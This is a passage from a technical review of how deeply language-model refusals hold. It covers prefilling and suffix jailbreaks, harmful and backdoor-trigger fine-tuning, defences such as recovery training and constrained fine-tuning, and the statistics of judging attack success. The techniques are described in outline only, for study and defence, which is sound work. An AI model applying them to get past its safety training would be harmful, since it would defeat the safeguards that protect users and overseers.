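The prefilling test applies the same kind of disturbance as the training. Optimized suffixes are a harder test, and the improvement against them was smaller. Qi and colleagues optimized new suffixes against the deepened model instead of just reusing ones that worked on the original, and reported the three most successful of ten runs. But the optimization still aimed only at an agreeing opening and didn't account for the model's new ability to return to a refusal afterward. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that attacks adapted to their methods might succeed.

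It is also unclear how much of the improvement against suffixes comes from depth. In one example, the deepened model refuses at once despite the suffix, and in another it starts to agree and then corrects itself. Only the second response requires a deep refusal. Half of the training examples were ordinary refusals, which may also have strengthened the opening of the refusal. The experiment with different cuts rules out this explanation for prefilling, but it didn't include suffix attacks.

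For requests disguised as programming tasks, the training lowered the attack success rate only from 82.5% to 53.5%. A model probably has to recognize harm before it can switch to a refusal, and recovery examples do little to help it recognize harm that is disguised.

Recovery examples gave only partial protection against harmful fine-tuning, which raised the deepened model's attack success rate (ASR) to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model. Fine-tuning that planted a hidden trigger phrase raised the deepened model's ASR to 80.0% when the phrase was present. Harmless fine-tuning did far less damage to the deepened model than to the original. After training on summaries, the deepened model's ASR was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original, and it had learned the task equally well.

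The difference may arise because harmless fine-tuning mainly disturbs how answers begin, and a model that can recover from a bad beginning is protected against that. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also trains the words after the opening, which recovery training had changed. The extra safety training may have helped too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth as well as the prefilling experiment does.

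### A penalty for failing to recover

Young proposes changing the training objective itself, so that it rewards turning back even where the harm is already settled. The new objective is

λ · (expected harm) + μ · Σ γ^(t−1) · (1 − p_t) + D(P ‖ P_base).

Here p_t is the chance that the model writes a recovery token, such as "Sorry", at position t of a harmful answer, averaged over a fixed collection of harmful openings. The number μ sets the size of the penalty for not recovering. The discount γ is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes the penalty smaller at later positions.

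Beyond the harm horizon, the point after which no later word changes the harm score, the best solution has a simple form. If the base model recovers with probability p₀, the trained model should recover with probability p, where

ln( p/(1 − p) ) = ln( p₀/(1 − p₀) ) + β, with β = μ · γ^(t−1).

The penalty therefore adds β to the log-odds of recovering. If p₀ is 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. A penalty of 5 multiplies them by e⁵, about 148, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or a 60% probability of recovering at a single token. If that probability stayed the same for five tokens in a row, the model would recover within those five tokens 99% of the time.

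With γ = 1, the shift is the same throughout the answer. With γ = 0.9, it falls from 5 at the first token to about 0.6 at the twenty-first, where it raises a 1% chance to only 1.8%. The starting probability also matters. If the base model would recover once in a million tries, a penalty of 5 raises the chance to 0.015%, and raising it to 50% requires a penalty of 13.8.

Making refusals deeper also increases KL divergence. Raising the chance of recovery from 1% to 60% adds 2.09 at that position, compared with 1.34 in the earlier example, where training replaced "Sure" with "Sorry". With γ = 1, the divergence increases at every position, so the total grows with the length of the answer. Young expects this to reduce fluency or knowledge.

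That estimate may be too high, because the formula gives each harmful opening the same weight in the recovery penalty and in the KL divergence. In the objective as written, the KL divergence averages over the model's own answers, and a safety-trained model rarely writes harmful openings. Young notes that β must then be multiplied by how much more common an opening is in the fixed collection than in the model's answers. If an opening is 100 times as common in the collection, a β of 5 acts like 500, and the best solution is to recover almost every time.

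A more serious weakness is that the penalty rewards a single word instead of a full refusal. A model could write "I" or "Sorry" and then continue the harmful answer. Language models tend to continue a refusal once they begin one, but training that relied on this would create another shallow refusal, only later in the answer. Recovery examples avoid this problem because they train the whole refusal.

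Young presents the penalty as a theoretical basis for recovery examples but reports no experiments with it. Because the theory gives each position its own parameters, it also can't explain why training on openings of up to 25 tokens helped at 160 tokens.

### How deep must a refusal reach?

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, look for the best alignment depth by treating a language model as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A language model fits this definition if the state is all the text currently in its context window.

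In this account, a refusal is secure if the model stays in it once it has begun. A state that the process never leaves is called absorbing, and training should bring refusals close to that. Kao and colleagues assume that each training step makes staying in a refusal more likely, by an amount that starts at the learning rate α and shrinks by a factor γ each time. To bring the chance of leaving below δ, the number of steps T must satisfy

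T > ln( δ(1 − γ) ) / ln γ − 1.

For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this gives 65 steps. The learning rate must also exceed a threshold that can differ with the refusal's position. In one of the paper's examples, the threshold is 0.06 for a refusal at position 1 and 0.08 for one at position 2. A learning rate of 0.075 makes only the first refusal nearly absorbing, so the safety depth is 1, while a rate of 0.09 makes both nearly absorbing and raises the depth to 2.

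A developer can use this calculation to find how deep a given amount of training reaches, but not how deep a refusal needs to be. The corollary is also wrong to conclude that every position up to the safety depth is secure, because that doesn't follow. If the two thresholds in the example were swapped, a learning rate of 0.075 would secure position 2 but not position 1, and the formula would still give a depth of 2.

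A larger problem is that the theorem is about leaving a refusal, while prefilling tests whether a model can start refusing in the middle of a harmful answer. In the paper's simplest example, the chance of moving from other text into a refusal is 20% both before and after training. Experiments such as the one with different cuts are still needed to find out whether a model can do this in practice. Even recovery training has a limit. A version of Gemma 2 9B trained this way refused only about half of the requests after 500 prefilled tokens.

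Kao and colleagues also propose rotating the phrases in each training example, so that the refusal takes every position in turn instead of a random one. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2B on 100 harmful instructions and scored the safety of its answers to HEx-PHI from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.35 without this training, 0.42 with refusals at the start, 0.46 with refusals at random positions and 0.61 with rotation. The conference version, *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*, reports improvements in six models.

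These scores are weak evidence about depth. The judge model had only 1 billion parameters, and Kao and colleagues mention no prefilled openings or other attacks in the test. They also warn that rotation can make the model stick to states other than refusal, which might make it less useful, and they advise stopping training early. They did not test usefulness thoroughly, so the higher scores could partly reflect unnecessary refusals.

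### Using more models instead of deeper ones

The same paper suggests that a developer can make up for shallow refusals by combining several models, but whether this works depends on how they are combined. The table shows how often each model may fail under two of the paper's rules for combining models if the group is to fail on at most 1% of harmful requests.

| Number of models | Group fails if any model fails | Group fails if most models fail |
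|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10% | 2.0% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 19.7% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 34.8% |

Under the first rule, adding models makes the requirement stricter, although Kao and colleagues describe it as a lighter training burden for each model. A third rule, which averages the models' risks, sets a limit that doesn't depend on their number. Only majority voting allows weaker models in a larger group. The limit in that case is

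p ≤ 1/2 − √( ln(1/ε) / (2W) ),

where p is each model's failure rate, W is the number of models and ε is the failure rate allowed for the group.

Majority voting helps this much only if the models fail independently, and they probably don't. Chang and colleagues found that the same prompts tend to jailbreak even models with different pretraining. If a disguised request gets past most models, the majority vote is to comply. Running 25 models also takes about 25 times as much computation as running one.

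Kao and colleagues compared groups of three shallow models with a single Qwen2.5 model trained on refusals at random positions. The groups' safety scores were between about 0.9 and 1.0, while the single model's were lower and more varied. The formula can't explain this result, since the lowest failure rate it can guarantee with three models is 22%. Every method of combining the models did well, including those the theory doesn't favour.

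### Protecting the first five tokens

Constrained fine-tuning takes the opposite approach and protects the opening that shallow refusals depend on. Qi and colleagues designed it for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. For each token y_t of a training answer, the loss is

−(2/β_t) · ln σ( β_t · ln( π(y_t)/π_start(y_t) ) ),

where π_start is the model before fine-tuning and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). This loss has the same gradient as ordinary fine-tuning, multiplied by a weight of 2/(1 + ρ^β_t), where ρ is how many times as likely the token has become.

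At first ρ is 1, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Once a token has become 50 times as likely, the weight is 0.81 for β_t = 0.1 but only 0.0008 for β_t = 2. A large β_t therefore nearly stops training on a token soon after its probability starts to rise. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

The table compares this with applying the same constraint at every position. The ASR is for Llama 2 after harmful fine-tuning. The mathematics score is from a separate fine-tuning run on school mathematics, before which the model scored 25.5%.

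| Constraint | ASR | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| 0.1 at every position | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| 0.5 at every position | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| 2 at every position | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Mainly on the first five tokens | 4.6% | 37.4% |

A constraint applied evenly across the whole response barely protects the model if it is weak and prevents it from learning if it is strong. Concentrating the constraint on the opening tokens gives most of the protection and keeps about three quarters of the gain in mathematics. On Gemma, the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning fell from 81.6% to 1.9%, with no loss in mathematics.

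Some of the protection comes from warming up the learning rate. The constraint has no effect until the probabilities have moved, so Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without this warm-up, the ASR after harmful fine-tuning was 29.1% instead of 4.6%. Warm-up alone did not help against harmful examples, but on the summarization data it cut the ASR from 23.4% to 3.8%, while the constraint alone cut it only to 23.1%.

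This fits the timing of the damage. In a run of more than 600 steps on the summaries, the ASR reached 22.1% after ten steps and ended at 25.5%. According to Qi and colleagues, the first steps change the opening so much because the chat model usually starts with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", which the summaries lack.

Constrained fine-tuning protects shallow refusals but does not deepen them. The loss doesn't train the model to return to refusing after a harmful opening, so there is no reason to expect it to withstand prefilling better than before. It might do worse, because the weak constraint on later tokens lets the model learn the rest of the harmful answers. This wouldn't show up in an ASR of 4.6% on plain requests, which don't include prefilling.

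With the constraint, the model trained on recovery examples had an ASR of 5.2% after harmful fine-tuning, no better than the original model's 4.6%. Across all the fine-tuning tests, combining the two methods didn't consistently beat the constraint alone.

All three harmful fine-tuning attacks in these tests are older than the constraint, so none was designed to get around it. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also leave out the constraint and train with the ordinary loss. The mathematics and summarization scores measure how well the model learned its new task, but not whether it refused more harmless requests.

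### Newer methods

Any-Depth Alignment deepens refusals without training by inserting turn markers into the middle of an answer. This restored most refusals after long harmful openings, and Zhang and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible. The prefilled answers in their tests were ordinary harmful text, not text written to mislead the check. False alarms would stop harmless answers. The high accuracy of their classifier suggests that false alarms are rare, but they can add up over repeated checks. If each check wrongly stopped 0.5% of harmless answers, independently of the others, 20 checks would stop about 10% of them.

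Xie and colleagues propose randomly ablating the refusal direction during safety training, which means removing the part of a hidden state that lies along that direction. The model then has to learn to refuse without relying on that signal. If it spreads the refusal over several independent directions, ending the refusal takes a larger shift in the hidden state. But if the model still refuses without the original direction, that shows only that it learned what it was trained to do. An attack designed for this method would target whatever directions carry the refusal after training. Extra directions could also cause more refusals of harmless requests. If each of four signals wrongly triggered a refusal for 1% of harmless requests, independently of the others, the model would refuse almost 4% of them.

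In layer-wise adversarial training, Gu and colleagues shift the hidden states at particular layers in many directions instead of one, so that the model learns to keep its safe answer despite the shifts. This directly targets the weakness their tests exposed. Shifts chosen from the trained model's own gradients would be the natural attack to test it with, since they had been much more effective than random ones. Gu and colleagues checked whether the training reduced performance on mathematics and common-sense reasoning, but those tests can't detect new refusals of harmless requests.

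Zeroth-order refinement aims at refusals that survive changes to the weights. "Zeroth-order" means that training uses only values of the loss, without calculating its gradient directly. A standard way to do this is to shift all the weights w a little in a random direction z, then in the opposite direction, and compare the losses:

slope ≈ [ L(w + εz) − L(w − εz) ] / (2ε).

Here L is the loss and ε is the size of the shift. The method samples the loss around the current weights, so it tends to favour weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Liu and colleagues used it for the short final stage after their extra safety training, where it lowered most ASRs only slightly further. Their disturbances were rounding and random noise, not deliberate attacks. A low loss at nearby weights also doesn't show that the model correctly separates harmful from harmless requests.

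Reasoning-based safety training, in which the model explains why a request is safe or harmful before it answers, can make a model safer without making it less useful. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, all three models had a lower ASR on StrongREJECT and refused fewer harmless requests after this training than after plain fine-tuning. On the jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, it helped two models slightly and didn't help the third.

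Those prompts also weren't written to attack the reasoning. In *ShallowDefend*, the model writes a decision before it replies, and forcing the decision "refuse" always produced a safe reply. If forcing the opposite decision produces a harmful reply just as reliably, the refusal still depends on a few tokens, which now come after the reasoning instead of at the start of the answer.

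## How to run and read a measurement of alignment depth

An evaluator comparing the depth of two models' refusals has to make several choices before the first test, and each can change the result. The procedure below works for any kind of perturbation. "Dose" means the perturbation's size, such as the number of prefilled tokens or training steps.

1. Choose one kind of perturbation, and split the harmful requests at random into a set for preparing the test and a set for the final measurement.
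2. On the first set, choose the doses, the number of answers per dose, the judge and the rule for deciding that a refusal has failed. Use the same choices for every model.
3. Test each request without a perturbation, to find out how often the model refuses to begin with.
4. Raise the dose in steps until most refusals fail or the model can no longer do ordinary tasks.
5. For each request, record the dose at which the refusal failed, or the highest dose it survived.
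6. Repeat the test on the second set, and report the whole curve from that set along with the requests that failed first and those that held out longest.

### Choosing a measure and a scale

| Measure | Unit | Access needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variations of a request | Attempts until failure, or the effective barrier | Ordinary use, with many queries | Attackers who learn from each answer |
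| Prefilling curve | Prefilled tokens | Control over the start of the answer | Disguised requests and changes to the weights |
| Shifts of hidden states | Length of the shift relative to the hidden state | The running network | Whether any prompt has the same effect |
| Further training | Steps or examples, with fixed settings | The weights or a fine-tuning service | Other training data and settings |
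| KL profile | KL divergence at each position | Next-token probabilities of the model and its base model | Whether the change made the model safer |

The best measure depends on how people will use the model. For a chat service that doesn't allow prefilling, the number of attempts needed to jailbreak the model matters most, while a developer about to publish a model's weights needs to know how much further training its refusals survive.

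Results reported in the same unit may not be on the same scale. Biroli, for example, tuned the noise to each model, so firmer models got more of it. An evaluator could instead express the noise as a percentage of the average embedding's length and report how much it takes to reach a fixed failure rate. If a typical request fails in 5% of attempts at 10% noise on one model and at 20% noise on another, the second model withstands twice as much noise relative to its embeddings.

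The rest of the set-up also has to stay the same. In Machado and colleagues' test with encoded requests, Mistral 7B Anthropic had a lower ASR than Zephyr 7B DPO with a safety system message (8.3% against 11.7%). Without that message, the order reversed (16.5% against 10.4%). With 520 requests, the first gap could be due to chance, but the second probably isn't. If developers deploy their models with different system messages, the evaluator can test each model both ways.

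### Requests that never fail

Suppose a tester prefills the start of the model's answers to ten requests. Six refusals fail, at 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 tokens, and four survive the longest prefill, 160 tokens. Half of the ten refusals have failed by 40 tokens, so the alignment depth at a 50% threshold is 40. If the tester left out the four survivors because they never failed, half of the remaining six would have failed by 10 tokens, and the depth would appear to be 10.

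Refusals that survive every dose should stay in the data as censored observations, a term from medical statistics for patients who are still alive when a study ends. Their failure dose is unknown, but it lies above the highest dose tested. If at least half of the refusals fail, the tester can find the median failure dose without further assumptions. To estimate an average, the tester has to assume how failure doses are distributed above the tested range.

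Dropping the firmest refusals makes every model look weaker, especially the models with the most firm refusals. Biroli reports that 10 of 100 requests never got a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in 1,280 tries each. An estimate that dropped 20 requests, mostly because they had too few harmful answers to fit separately, gave a mean effective barrier of 2.05, compared with 2.75 when all 100 were included. Including the dropped requests raises the number of attempts a typical request needs for an even chance of success from about 5 to about 10.

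*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) also treats the number of attempts until an unsafe answer as a survival time. Censoring can bias a direct estimate of that number, so the method predicts a lower bound for each new prompt and calibrates it to make it reliable. A provider could use this bound to limit how many times a user can try a risky prompt.

With prefilling, a refusal that fails at one dose may hold at a higher one. The ASR of the original Llama 2 chat model was 57.0% with 40 prefilled tokens but 47.9% with 160. A tester should therefore record the result at every dose instead of stopping at the first failure, and sample the same number of answers each time. Otherwise, a model tested at more doses has more chances to fail.

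### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts at one request and the model refuses every time. If each attempt has probability p of success, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. This is 5% when p is about 1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is no higher than about 1%. A quick estimate of this bound is 3 divided by the number of attempts.

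A failure rate of 1% still gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer within 100 attempts. So 300 refusals in a row don't rule out that a user with 100 attempts will probably succeed. To show with 95% confidence that the risk within N attempts is at most r, a tester needs roughly

n = 3N / ( −ln(1 − r) )

trials without a failure. Limiting the risk within 100 attempts to 5% takes about 5,800 trials. For 400 requests, that would be 2.3 million answers, and the judge would have to make no false alarms. Forecasting methods need fewer trials because they assume a pattern in how failure rates vary between requests.

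More attempts per request can't make up for having too few requests. With 100 requests and an attack success rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%, however precisely the tester has measured each request. With 400 requests, it runs from about 45% to 55%. When comparing two models, it helps to give both the same requests and compare their results on each one, because some requests are harder than others to jailbreak on any model.

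Such calculations are rare in published work. Machado and colleagues looked at 40 papers on jailbreaks and safety evaluation and found only four that used statistical methods to analyse the ASR in more depth.

### When judges disagree

Biroli had two automated judges label the same answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% as harmful, and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. Biroli then labelled 500 answers by hand, without seeing the judges' labels, to check how many flags were correct. The last two columns below give the mean effective barriers calculated from each judge's labels for this model and its 7-billion-parameter version.

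| Judge | Answers flagged, 3B | Flags upheld, 3B | Barrier, 3B | Barrier, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 4.4% | 14% | 3.07 | 4.40 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.3% | 79% | 6.53 | 6.07 |
| Both must flag | 0.1% | 88% | 7.56 | 6.74 |

The 7B model has the higher barrier with Granite Guardian as the judge, but the order reverses with the HarmBench classifier. The answers were the same in every row, so the choice of judge alone changed the ranking. Neither row shows which model is more robust, because the two models received different amounts of noise.

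The stricter judge also missed a lot. Of the harmful answers that at least one judge flagged, Granite Guardian caught 85% and the HarmBench classifier 30%. Neither judge flagged about 95% of the run's 4 million answers, and Biroli found 3 harmful answers in a sample of 96 of these. If that share holds for the rest, the judges missed around 120,000 harmful answers, about four times as many as they found between them. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on three answers, but it shows why an audit should include answers that no judge flagged.

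False alarms matter most for the firmest refusals. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 answers that only Granite Guardian flagged were harmful. It wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the answers to these requests, which is enough to make a refusal that never breaks appear to break within about 50 attempts.

The same problem arises whenever harmful answers are rare. Suppose a judge catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If half of the answers are harmful, 99% of its flags are correct, but if only one answer in 200 is harmful, about a third of them are. The judge's flags can therefore be mostly right for a weakly trained model and mostly wrong for a strongly trained one, which makes the difference between the two models look smaller than it is.

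*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 596 answers. Precision is the share of a judge's flags that are right, and recall is the share of harmful answers that it flags. Together with the ASR from the human labels, about 45%, they determine the ASR that each judge would report on these answers.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported ASR |
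|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The last three are general chat models with a short grading instruction. Gao did not tune that instruction, so better wording might have raised their recall. The answers in Gao's test came from a set built to validate the HarmBench classifier, which may be partly why its recall was 97.4% there and much lower in Biroli's audit. The answers in Biroli's audit were also shorter, came from disturbed prompts, and counted as harmful even if the harmful content was partial or degraded. A judge's performance on one kind of answer may not carry over to another, so testers need to check the judge on answers from their own experiment.

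Gao suggests multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful responses the judge missed. For the 7B Qwen judge, it would lower an estimate that is already far too low. If the tester knows the judge's recall, dividing by it as well corrects both errors.

Neither correction can be applied directly to ASR@N. Suppose a judge flags 4.4% of the answers to a request and 14% of its flags are right. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one flag is 99%, and multiplying that by the judge's precision gives 14%. But a correct flag comes up in about 0.6% of attempts, so the chance of at least one correct flag in 100 attempts is 46%. The tester has to correct the per-attempt rate before calculating ASR@N from it.

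*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) applies the simpler correction to several attacks. On one model, the correction moved random variations from the highest reported ASR to the lowest. It may be too large for an attack with thousands of attempts, although the paper also shows that a single flag is weak evidence of such an attack's success. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request. A tester could also have a person read the flagged answers in order until one is harmful, then record that attempt as the point of failure. At a precision of 14%, this takes about seven readings per request on average, though the hardest requests may take many more.

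Using more judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. The same paper compared four judges with human labels and found that their accuracy was close to chance. On plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time. These figures exaggerate the problem, because people labelled only answers that another judge had flagged, which left out the easy refusals. But for several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

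Searching for refusal phrases isn't a good substitute for a judge model either. Halder and colleagues tested four closed models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4, and measured a higher attack success rate (ASR) with phrase matching than with a judge model.

### Compliance is not the same as harm

A model can stop refusing and still give a useless answer. It is hard to check the quality of truly dangerous instructions, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, either by training or through a system message, and then jailbroke them. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

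tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before.

"Accuracy before" is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse the subject, and "accuracy after" counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, the tax reached 91%, leaving an accuracy of about 8%. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, and an attack's success rate was a poor predictor of its tax.

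Nikolić and colleagues also used a released model's existing refusals. They reworded mathematics problems to sound criminal, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them. Two attacks got answers to more than 99% of these problems, but accuracy was up to 26% lower than on problems with equally strange, harmless wording.

A wrong answer still shows that the refusal failed, so it counts as a failure when measuring alignment depth, though it counts for less when estimating how much harm someone could do. Testers should record compliance and quality separately. Otherwise, if the judge requires useful content, ASR may fall at high doses only because the answers have become worse. The tax on mathematics may also be a poor guide to other tasks, since an attack that ruins multi-step calculations might have little effect on a fraudulent email.

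### Two controls for every measurement

The first control is the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, since a model can look robust just by refusing too much. The evaluator should also apply the perturbation to these requests. With prefilling, for example, the model should continue a harmless answer from the beginning it is given. A model trained to recover from harmful openings may have learned to abandon harmless ones too.

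The other control is to measure performance on ordinary tasks at every dose, which shows whether the perturbation damages refusals in particular or the whole network. An evaluator can set a limit on lost accuracy in advance, as Hossain and colleagues did, and should include some tasks with written answers to catch garbled prose.

Testing a model on ordinary tasks also shows whether the safety training itself made it less capable. Nikolić and colleagues checked this for Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 83.6% of questions on the humanities and social sciences correctly before it was trained to refuse mathematics and 84.6% afterward. The refusal training had therefore not caused a general loss of ability that could be mistaken for a jailbreak tax.

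### Reporting the curve

A full curve lets readers choose their own threshold and see whether the ranking of two models changes as the dose rises. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) plots the jailbreak rate against the number of answers sampled, with 95% bootstrap intervals. A bootstrap resamples the data at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time to see how much it varies. In this study, much of the rise in the jailbreak rate came between small and moderate numbers of answers, and the results remained uncertain where jailbreaks were rare.

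To compare two models, an evaluator can repeatedly draw a random set of the test requests and recalculate the difference in depth, using the same set for both models. If one model has greater depth in nearly every draw, the result probably doesn't depend on a few requests. This check doesn't account for chance differences between training runs, so a claim about a training method still needs several runs.

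The result also depends on the kind of request tested. Biroli tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two public sets of requests, with the same noise and the HarmBench classifier as judge. After 10,000 variations, 5 of 400 AdvBench requests had never broken. After 1,950 variations, 86 of 200 HarmBench requests (43%) had never broken. Fewer attempts explain only part of this difference, because the law fitted to the AdvBench requests predicts that about 17% of them would survive 1,950 variations. Holding back half of one set can show that a result doesn't depend on the particular requests used to prepare the test, but checking whether it holds for other kinds of request requires a second set.
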